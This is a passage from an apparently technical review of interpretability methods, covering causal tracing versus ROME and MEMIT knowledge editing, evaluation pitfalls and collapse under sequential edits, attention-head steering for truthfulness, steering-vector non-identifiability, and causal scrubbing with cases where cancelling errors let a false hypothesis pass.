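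Those percentages partly reflect how easy the test was. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so that one layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%, and tracing had little variation left to explain. The scores on paraphrases are more informative, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation. Adding the tracing effect raised that to only 30.3%, even though most of the variation was still unexplained.

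Hase and colleagues next considered whether they had chosen the wrong kind of edit. Tracing restores a model's true answer after noise is added to the prompt, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. They designed four other tasks, some closer to what tracing does, and ran these and the original task with four editing methods. Two were ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The other two fine-tuned either one layer or five, with a limit on how far any weight could move.

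| Task, for the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain | Most that tracing added to the variation explained, with any method |
|---|---|
| Make the model say "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 points |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Make it say "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

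The last task copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. The conclusion held for GPT-2 XL, for a second data set (ZsRE), and for a different localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, which rules out the explanation that facts are too spread out for the choice of layer to matter.

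### What tracing can still tell an editor

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing answers a different question from editing, and they did not conclude that it is wrong. Tracing finds where the activations carry information about a fact during a run, while an editor wants to know where changing the weights will best alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute.

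This defence protects tracing but undermines the original argument. If an edit can override a fact from a layer that does not hold it, then a successful edit in the traced layer is no evidence that the fact was held there.

Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact equally well, so no single layer should be uniquely good for editing. This conjecture fits the results of both groups, but if it is right, an edit's success cannot show which layer the model was using.

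Causal tracing may have been more helpful with other choices, such as which token to edit. It highlighted the last subject token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with identifying this token, but note that testing the token choice fact by fact would provide stronger evidence. Their results cover two models of at most 6 billion parameters and short English prompts about simple facts.

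Newer work suggests that how well causal tracing predicts where edits work depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing scores had dropped. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so a fault specific to causal tracing does not explain the difference. These correlations compare layers, while Hase and colleagues compared facts, so even the high correlation does not contradict their findings. The researchers chose which layers to edit by trying edits.

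The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. For the Space Needle, a rephrasing moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but someone who wants to edit a single layer would have to choose between the different layers. There is a similar doubt about using localisation to select attention heads, since randomly chosen heads can be as good for steering a model towards truthful answers.

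### One edited fact and its consequences

An edit could be useful even if the reason for choosing its location was wrong. Whether it is useful depends on what else it changes. In one example, Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL treat Pierre Curie's field as medicine instead of physics. The change carried over to new wordings. The edited model wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician", and in another text that he had invented the first vaccine. The change did not spread to Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the model placed in astronomy before and after the edit.

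Someone who came to believe that Pierre Curie was a doctor would also conclude that Marie Curie had married a doctor, but would not change their mind about where Pierre was born. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for testing such consequences. The paper illustrates the benchmark's six criteria by giving the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

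| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has this brother |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
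| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The edits covered 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. Wrong answers therefore could not be explained by a failed edit or a gap in the model's earlier knowledge.

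On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% for logical generalisation and just under 38% for each kind of compositionality. MEMIT's scores were similar. Both methods handled aliases well. ROME's score of 37.6% for relation specificity may be the most worrying result for a user. The model had answered all of those questions about the edited subject correctly before the edit, and the right answers had not changed, so the edit had damaged most of the tested knowledge about that subject. A check on Millikan would not detect this damage because he is a different person.

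Logical generalisation was worse for edits to well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, it fell from 53.8% for random facts to 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject. Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 XL. The model still gave the old answer in 27% of them, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 31%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in 42%.

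They compared these methods with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact, without changing any weights. On average, the prompt beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. A model can evidently reason better from a fact in its prompt than from one that ROME has written into its weights. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

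Another test of an edit is negation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives an example in which an edited model tends to produce the target answer whether the prompt contains "is" or "is not", and whether the edit asserted or denied the fact. The paper suggests that such edits may create a shortcut from the subject to the target word without changing the meaning the model attaches to the subject. Unedited language models also sometimes mishandle negation, so the example is strongest as evidence when the model handled "not" correctly before the edit.

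### Answering without help from the test

The near-perfect scores for simple edits also depended on how researchers ran the tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct models' wrong answers to questions from three standard question-answering data sets, then evaluated the edited models like any other question-answering system. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate across six editing methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2% in the new tests.

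The gap came mainly from the change in scoring, not from the new questions. Edits on the new questions still succeeded about 96% of the time under the old scoring, averaged over three models, while edits on the older ZsRE data set succeeded only 43.8% of the time under the new scoring. Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four features of the old tests.

Older tests of model edits used the same bare prompt that had been used to make the edit, whereas a real question may come with instructions or other context. They also used teacher forcing, which means that after each token, the test feeds the model the correct token in place of the one it produced. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model gets the first name wrong, the test supplies "Horacio" anyway and gives the model credit if it then produces "Coppola". The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the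 correct answer and gave partial marks for matching tokens, whereas a newer evaluation uses a separate language model to judge the whole answer.

Yang and colleagues varied these features in Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 of their questions. Their results show how the scores fell, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
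| Old test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Add task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, but stopping made the largest difference for all three methods. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". A user might accept the Röntgen answer, so the final row probably understates how often the new fact was present, but it fairly measures how often the edited model gave a usable reply.

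GRACE, a method that keeps edits in a separate memory, scored 99.8% on the old test, higher than ROME, but zero under the final conditions.

### Thousands of edits

Facts keep changing, so a developer who relied on editing would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and then tested all of them. Average success across methods and models was about 9%, and ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20 edits, each new batch damaged the earlier ones, and later batches were also less effective.

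Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain much of this from the update formulas. MEMIT looks for the change Δ to the original weights *W*₀ that minimises

λ₁‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K* − *V*‖² + λ₂‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, with keys *K* and values *V*, and the second is the error on a sample of associations the model already had. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The sum includes every edit if a developer makes them all in one batch. But if the developer applies the formula separately for each edit, neither term includes the earlier edits, so a new edit can overwrite them.

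Some later methods also protect the keys of earlier edits during each update. Liu and colleagues derive a sequential update that gives the same weights as making all the edits in one batch. They also prove upper limits on the size of the weights after *t* edits. The limit grows in proportion to *t* for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows with log *t* for methods that protect them, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent method. These limits describe the worst case, but the measured sizes followed the same order.

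On Llama-3-8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that protects existing knowledge more strictly, failed within about 2,000 sequential edits. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT lasted much longer on Qwen3-8B. MMLU in the table is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
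| Gives it for paraphrases | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its original output on unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Liu and colleagues present this as strong performance, and it is strong at preserving the edits and general ability. But the third row is hard to reconcile with precise editing. Taken at face value, it means that about nine in ten outputs on unrelated prompts had already changed after the first 1,000 edits, a change barely reflected in the MMLU score. The third-row score on ZsRE was about 38%. The guarantee of equivalence to a batch holds only for edits to a single layer, or to several layers with independent objectives, whereas MEMIT's standard procedure makes later layers depend on earlier ones.

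In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the damage. They decomposed the weight matrices into directions ranked by how strongly each matrix acts along them, and found that general ability depends closely on the strongest ones. Repeated edits gradually disrupt those directions. Protecting them improved both the edits and general performance in tests of up to 20,000 edits. This intervention, judged on general benchmarks, supports the explanation better than the correlation alone. The two explanations are compatible, because an update can both make the weights larger and disrupt their strongest directions.

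### Damage outside the usual scores

A developer who measures only the edited facts can miss that the whole model has collapsed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. The locate-then-edit methods ran with their published settings. Three of the edited models, including Qwen2.5-7B with AlphaEdit and Mistral-7B with MEMIT, fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and the standard checks on similar subjects looked normal. This is consistent with the near-zero scores from Yang and colleagues, who required the model to write out a correct answer. A model that is no longer usable can still get a perfect score on a test that only compares the probabilities of two candidate answers.

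MEMIT did less obvious harm to Qwen, lowering its MMLU score from 62.75% to 60.5%. Anand then gave this model documents that contradicted its learned answers about unedited facts, and measured how strongly it favored each document's answer over the learned one. A useful model should be most confident when it chooses correctly, so that a developer can let it answer those cases and decline the rest. Anand measured this with the error rate averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, which MEMIT raised by 0.102.

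To test whether any disturbance of the weights would cause the same harm, Anand added random noise to the same layers. Noise of the same size as an edit raised the error measure by 0.005. Noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37.25% raised it by 0.088, but MEMIT raised it by more while leaving MMLU almost intact. The harm therefore comes from something particular to editing, though not from locating facts first, because a gentle form of fine-tuning that involved no tracing raised the error measure by 0.107 without changing the MMLU score.

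MEMIT also reduced accuracy in answering questions from retrieved documents, from 59.2% to 45.4%. Anand made the test difficult by giving each question a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

Anand also tried to find the layer responsible. MEMIT had changed five layers, and together the changes had shrunk the spread of the model's preferences between document and memory by 38%. Removing the change from any one layer undid about half of the shrinkage. Applying it to any one layer alone had almost no effect, so testing each change on its own would have made all five look harmless.

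## Steering truthfulness through selected attention heads

Researchers also make localisation claims about broad behaviours, such as telling the truth, and test them with edits that leave the weights unchanged. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes to find attention heads that seemed to carry information about truth, then steered a model through those heads. They started from the finding that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. They took this as a sign that the model has information about truth that doesn't reach its output.

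### From a probe to a steering vector

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. Li and colleagues ran 5,918 question-and-answer pairs through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 probes, one per head. Many did no better than chance on validation data, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

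Inference-time intervention (ITI) keeps the heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to the output of each one, at every token the model writes. For one layer, leaving out the MLP, the edited residual stream is

*r* new = *r* + Σ *W*ₕ(*o*ₕ + *α* *σ*ₕ *u*ₕ)

Here *o*ₕ is the output of head *h*, and *W*ₕ maps it into the residual stream. The direction *u*ₕ points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. *σ*ₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and *α* sets the strength. The added term is zero for heads that the probes did not select.

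A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge the answers. ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

Li and colleagues ran several controls on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each.

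| Edit | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random directions | 31.2% |
| Steering every head | 35.4% |
| The probes' own directions, selected heads | 34.8% |
| Difference of averages, selected heads | 42.3% |

They found the directions on one half of the questions and tested them on the other. With no further tuning, the edit also raised accuracy on three other benchmarks, including MMLU, where it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. This is good evidence that the edit works, though putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better, scoring 49.5% against the edit's 43.5% when both used 5% of the questions.

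The evidence that the choice of heads matters is weaker. The random directions test only the choice of direction, and steering every head doesn't show how steering an equally small set of other heads would perform. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what ITI does inside the model, but they concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play an outsized role in truthfulness.

### Random heads, with the original edit and with the best one

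In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran the missing comparison with random heads on Alpaca-7B. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, then drew 16 heads at random and computed ITI vectors for those in the same way. They repeated the random draw 16 times and tried a range of steering strengths. Steering through the selected heads scored much higher than steering through random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported that truthfulness is localised in the 16 selected heads.

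Wang and Veitch instead asked how well the best possible edit would do at each place. To find it, they used preference optimisation, a kind of training that shows a model pairs of answers and makes it favour one of each pair. For a true answer *y*⁺ and a false answer *y*⁻ to the same question, the method (called IPO) minimises

(log[π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − log[π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)] − 1/(2τ))²

where π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π is the edited model's. The training therefore widens the gap between true and false answers up to a target set by τ and then stops, which limits the damage to everything else.

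They confined the training to particular heads by giving the edit a restricted form. In each layer it adds

(*a*·*o*) *Wb*

to the residual stream, where *o* holds the outputs of all 32 heads end to end and *W* is the matrix that maps them into the stream. The vector *b* plays the part of the steering vector, and training can change only the entries that belong to the permitted heads. The vector *a* sets the strength, which now varies with the input.

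To estimate the best result this kind of edit could achieve, Wang and Veitch trained it with no restriction on heads. They describe this as fine-tuning the entire model, although it changes only the attention output matrices, by one rank-one update per layer. The unrestricted edit balanced truthful and informative answers almost perfectly, far better than ITI. Restricting the edit to the 16 selected heads barely reduced its performance, but this is weaker evidence for the localisation than it appears, because the edit often did just as well at 16 random heads, the same ones where ITI vectors had seemed useless.

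Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these edits matched the unrestricted edit, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. They picked out the five after seeing all 24 scores, so one or two might fail a retest on new questions. If all five hold up, the proportion suggests that about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, and probably at least 70. The other 19 edits did not match the unrestricted edit, so the choice of head does matter for editing, but probe accuracy is a poor guide to which head to choose.

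### Why the first comparison misled

In the first comparison, the random heads received worse steering vectors than the selected heads. ITI uses the same activations to choose heads and to compute their steering vectors, so a head that isn't selected tends to get a bad vector too. Wang and Veitch point out that the estimated vector for a head with low probe accuracy may be very noisy.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose a head's 128 activations vary independently, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher averages them over 2,000 true and 2,000 false answers. If the best linear probe on that head is right 83% of the time, the estimated direction will have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the real difference between the averages. If the best probe is right 52% of the time, the similarity falls to about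 0.27, and most of the vector is noise. The experiment would then compare accurate vectors at selected heads with nearly random vectors elsewhere, so a tiny p-value would be unsurprising regardless of what the heads do.

This also explains why steering every head did worse than steering a few. Steering more heads with ITI vectors added more noise, whereas the trained edit worked best with access to every layer. As Hase and colleagues found with facts, the places where information is easiest to detect are not necessarily the best places to edit.

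With trained edits, the selected heads still had one advantage over random heads, a slightly higher multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA. This score measures whether the model gives a true answer from a fixed list a higher probability than the false ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have some special connection to what the model "knows", as opposed to what it writes, but they don't consider the result rigorous evidence of this. Their caution seems right, because the probes used to select the heads were trained to classify fixed answers from the same benchmark, which makes the multiple-choice score less independent of the selection than the other score.

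### Whether a trained edit proves too much

A defender of the selected heads can object that the training built a new mechanism and so reveals little about the one the model already had. The form of the edit gives this objection some force. Only *b* is restricted to the permitted heads, while *a* can read from every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through one uninformative head can set its strength using the outputs of the other 31. For a single head, training fits 4,096 numbers in *a* and 128 in *b*, compared with 128 in an ITI vector. Wang and Veitch say they could have kept the strength constant but chose the flexible version because they wanted the best possible edit. Random heads might do worse with a constant strength.

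However, the objection undermines the case for the selected heads just as much. As with edited facts, an edit that works equally well elsewhere is no evidence of what the selected heads did before the edit. Using the original ITI vectors instead doesn't help much, since they also add something new. Li and colleagues' preferred setting shifted 48 heads by 15 standard deviations each, well outside the usual range of their activations, and by the same amount for every question.

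The objection does succeed against Wang and Veitch's stronger conclusion that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable". Their experiments can't establish this because all of them add something to the model. Ablation would be more informative. If removing the 16 selected heads made Alpaca much less truthful than removing 16 others, the unedited model would depend on them, even though an editor could get the same improvement by editing elsewhere. That dependence matters to anyone hoping to monitor a model's honesty by watching a few heads. Wang and Veitch argue that successful steering is no evidence that such a monitor would work, because changes in unrelated places can alter the behaviour.

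Their direct evidence covers one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. A single counterexample can refute the rule that a successful edit implies localisation, but it can't show how often the inference is wrong.

### Other behaviours and newer models

Later work suggests that probe accuracy is also an unreliable way to choose heads for other behaviours, even for edits that involve no training. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) took the 256 heads whose probes best detected each type of security flaw and ablated them one at a time. Depending on the flaw, the correlation between a head's probe rank and the effect of removing it was between −0.07 and 0.02, and the head whose removal had the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses an artificial reasoning task, choosing heads by how far apart their activations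 lay was not consistently better than choosing at random.

Probe accuracy also cannot determine which heads to steer when more heads score perfectly than the method will use. On one task in *RealControlBench* (2026), probes on 650 heads separated the validation examples perfectly. ITI was to steer only 48 heads, so the selection depended on how the software broke ties, and the steered model scored 0.0% on the task. This could happen if many heads carry a superficial cue in the examples but none of them controls the behaviour.

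In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) had more success selecting heads by a different criterion. They were trying to improve mathematical reasoning, but ITI with probe-selected heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of competition problems from 42.4% to 23.6%. They then ranked heads by how strongly each head's vector would push the first token of the reply towards tokens that usually open a correct answer. In a separate comparison, steering through eight heads chosen this way raised the score from a baseline of 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering through random heads from the same part of the network gave 41.1%, and using random directions at the chosen heads gave 39.7%.

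Location clearly mattered for that edit. But Dutta and colleagues used fixed vectors, as in Wang and Veitch's first comparison, so a trained edit at random heads might still work as well. The gain also has a simpler explanation than the one in their subtitle, *Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models*. The prompt asked for an answer without working, and the model's correct replies tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total". On this account, steering towards such openings makes the model work the problem out when it would otherwise have guessed. An easy control would be to start the reply with "To" and leave the activations unchanged.

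### Naming a direction by what it steers

If many places can produce the same behaviour, the direction added at one place may not be unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this for small edits in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. To a first approximation, adding *v* to the activations changes the output scores by *Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of slopes of the scores with respect to the activations. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*₀, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour which is the "real" one.

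They also derived two truthfulness vectors for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by different methods. The vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.32, yet their outputs differed in truthfulness by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This experiment is weaker support than the algebra, because two vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect at the tested strength. The algebra itself holds only for small edits.

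Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied the opposite case, in which one direction has several effects. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Hewitt tested two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic described in 2024. The first is that the sum of two features' vectors represents the presence of both features. The second is that a longer vector represents a more intense feature, or more confidence that the feature is present.

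In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. This could not happen if the approximation *Jv* held at all four strengths, because increasing the strength would then change the same output scores in the same proportions. In the second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

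A researcher who tried the first vector at one strength might label it "negative sentiment", while another who used a different strength would have equally good evidence for a different label. Successful steering therefore supports a claim about a vector at the strengths and in the combinations tested, but doesn't establish that the direction represents the concept.

Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, and critics may call them unnatural compared with a difference of averages or a sparse autoencoder feature. Hewitt replies that averages in such a high-dimensional space are odd too, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. The reply is fair, but the experiments don't show how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may really be linear.

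The truthfulness vectors are a milder, unintended example. As Li and colleagues increased the strength, the model gave more truthful answers but also said "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain point the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness fell. At high strengths, "caution" might describe the direction as well as "truth" does. The truthfulness score alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations, so the informativeness score matters for interpreting the direction as well as for judging how useful the answers are to the user.

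## Testing an explanation with causal scrubbing

An edit tests an interpretation only indirectly, because it can succeed for unrelated reasons. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test the interpretation itself before anyone bases an edit on it. It criticises the ad hoc methods researchers had been using to evaluate their explanations, such as Meng and colleagues' use of edited facts as evidence for where GPT-2 stores them.

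Causal scrubbing requires an explanation precise enough for a program to determine which activations should be interchangeable. The program then swaps all of them at once, and the experimenter measures how much of the model's performance remains.

### From an explanation to a set of swaps

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a graph *G* of the network's computation, a simpler graph *I* that is the explanation, and a map *c* that pairs each node of *I* with the component of *G* that supposedly computes it. *G* has a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. Under the hypothesis, any component without a partner in *I* is irrelevant.

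Redwood Research illustrates causal scrubbing with a small network that reads three numbers and answers "true" or "false". Components A, B and C each read all three numbers and pass their outputs to D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D answers "true" if either check succeeds, so C and the third number don't affect the answer.

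If this hypothesis is right, the experimenter can replace A's activation with the one from any input that gives the same result on A's check, and C's with the one from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, working backwards from the output. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".

1. D should depend only on whether either check succeeds, so the program draws another input for which at least one does, such as (8, 0, 4).
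2. For that input, A's check succeeds and B's fails. The program draws a separate input with the same result for each of them, such as (9, 1, 2) for A and (2, 3, 8) for B. For C it draws any input, such as (1, 1, 5).
3. A should use only the first number and B only the second. The program therefore keeps the 9 for A and the 3 for B, and fills in the other numbers from further random inputs.

A might run on (9, 7, 6), B on (6, 3, 1) and C on (1, 1, 5). D combines their outputs, and the program scores the answer against the original input, (5, 6, 7), which no component received. If the hypothesis is right, the answer will still be "true". If A actually checked whether the first number was greater than 5, the program would sometimes give it a 4 instead of a 9, and the answer would be wrong.

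Other methods test whether a component matters by setting its output to zero or to its average. Redwood Research prefers to substitute the component's output on another input, because the network might need C's output to have its usual size and variety even if, as the hypothesis claims, C carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling this way keeps those properties and removes only the connection with the right answer.

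Repeating the procedure for many inputs gives an average loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The score is

share of loss recovered = (*L* baseline − *L* scrubbed) / (*L* baseline − *L* original)

A score of 100% means the swaps did no harm on average, and 0% means the scrubbed network did no better than the baseline.

### Matching brackets and predicting repeated names

The researchers first tried the method on a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They had already worked out by other means how it seemed to do this. Two heads check that there are as many opening as closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one. A third checks that no bracket closes before it opens.

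The original loss was 0.0003. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the network's answers no longer matched them, which raised the loss to 4.30.

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three heads, but the first two check only for equal numbers | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The three heads as described above | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
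| The same, and how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The three heads, and how the third gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of this together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The score tends to fall as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because more detail permits more swaps. The full version combines activations from up to 51 different inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but wrong or incomplete in several details.

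Those percentages look better than they are, and recovering 72% of the loss doesn't mean that the researchers understood 72% of the network. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.573. That is a score of 87% on the scale above, well ahead of the full explanation's 72%. The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They had chosen shuffled labels as the baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes, including its very confident ones, which add a lot to the loss when they are wrong. Their explanation does contain real information, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, and always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time.

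The second test concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds what followed "urs" last time and makes "ley" a more likely prediction. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from wherever they match. In the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the token embeddings. The key comes from a head in the layer below that copies each token's identity to the next position.

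*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model without MLPs. The baseline loss, measured when the induction heads receive a different text, was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the original model.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
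| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace three of those with a simple approximation, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account explained about a third of what the induction heads contributed, but someone who tested only the value would have been satisfied with it. The fourth hypothesis scored highest, but the researchers preferred the last one because it describes more fully what the heads do. They used the score to guide each revision, so the final 86% is not an independent result. They made only four revisions and had plenty of text, so the score is probably only slightly inflated.

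These results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the field was unlikely to produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and that people who use a model's internals should judge their techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks. A reply to Shlegeris pointed out that the method had worked quite well on very small models, where it supported an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic.

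### Programs with known answers

A low score might mean that the explanation is wrong or that the test is unreliable, and for a trained network there is no known correct explanation to check against. So in 2023, other researchers applied Redwood's code to small programs they had written themselves. One program adds four digits from left to right, computing three sums in turn. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the program could have added the digits.

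Causal scrubbing gave the correct hypothesis an error of zero. It also gave zero error when the hypothesis swapped the first two digits, which is right because their sum is the same either way. In this experiment the method rejected wrong hypotheses and ranked them by how many intermediate sums they got wrong, with more wrong sums producing a larger error. Shuffled labels gave a mean squared error of 68.2.

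Causal scrubbing failed on a program that adds a list of numbers but always returns 2 too many. The last number in each list is 1 or −1. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores this number, so scrubbing replaced it with one from a random list.

- Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the answer is still off by 2.
- A quarter of the time it turns 1 into −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct.
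- A quarter of the time it turns −1 into 1, which makes the answer off by 4.

The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. In another example, the program returns the first of two bits when the right answer depends on both, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The average error is again unchanged. That example is less convincing because shuffled labels give the same error, so the share recovered would be zero divided by zero.

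### How errors cancel

The same thing can happen with less extreme errors. Suppose a component adds 0.2 to the output for two inputs and 0.8 for two others. The hypothesis wrongly treats this component as irrelevant, so one permitted swap exchanges its activations between the two pairs.

| Right answer | Original output | Output after swap | Original loss | Loss after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
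| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The average loss is 0.5 before and after the swap. Pairing outputs with labels at random gives a baseline of 1.525, so the score is (1.525 − 0.5) / (1.525 − 0.5), or 100%. Averaging over all permitted swaps gives the same result, because the component still contributes 0.2 and 0.8 equally often.

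Comparing the outputs for each input exposes the mistake, since every output has moved by 0.6. If the component were irrelevant, none would have moved. Comparing losses for each input would also work here, but it would miss an output that moves from 1.2 to 0.8 when the right answer is 1, because the loss is 0.2 both times.

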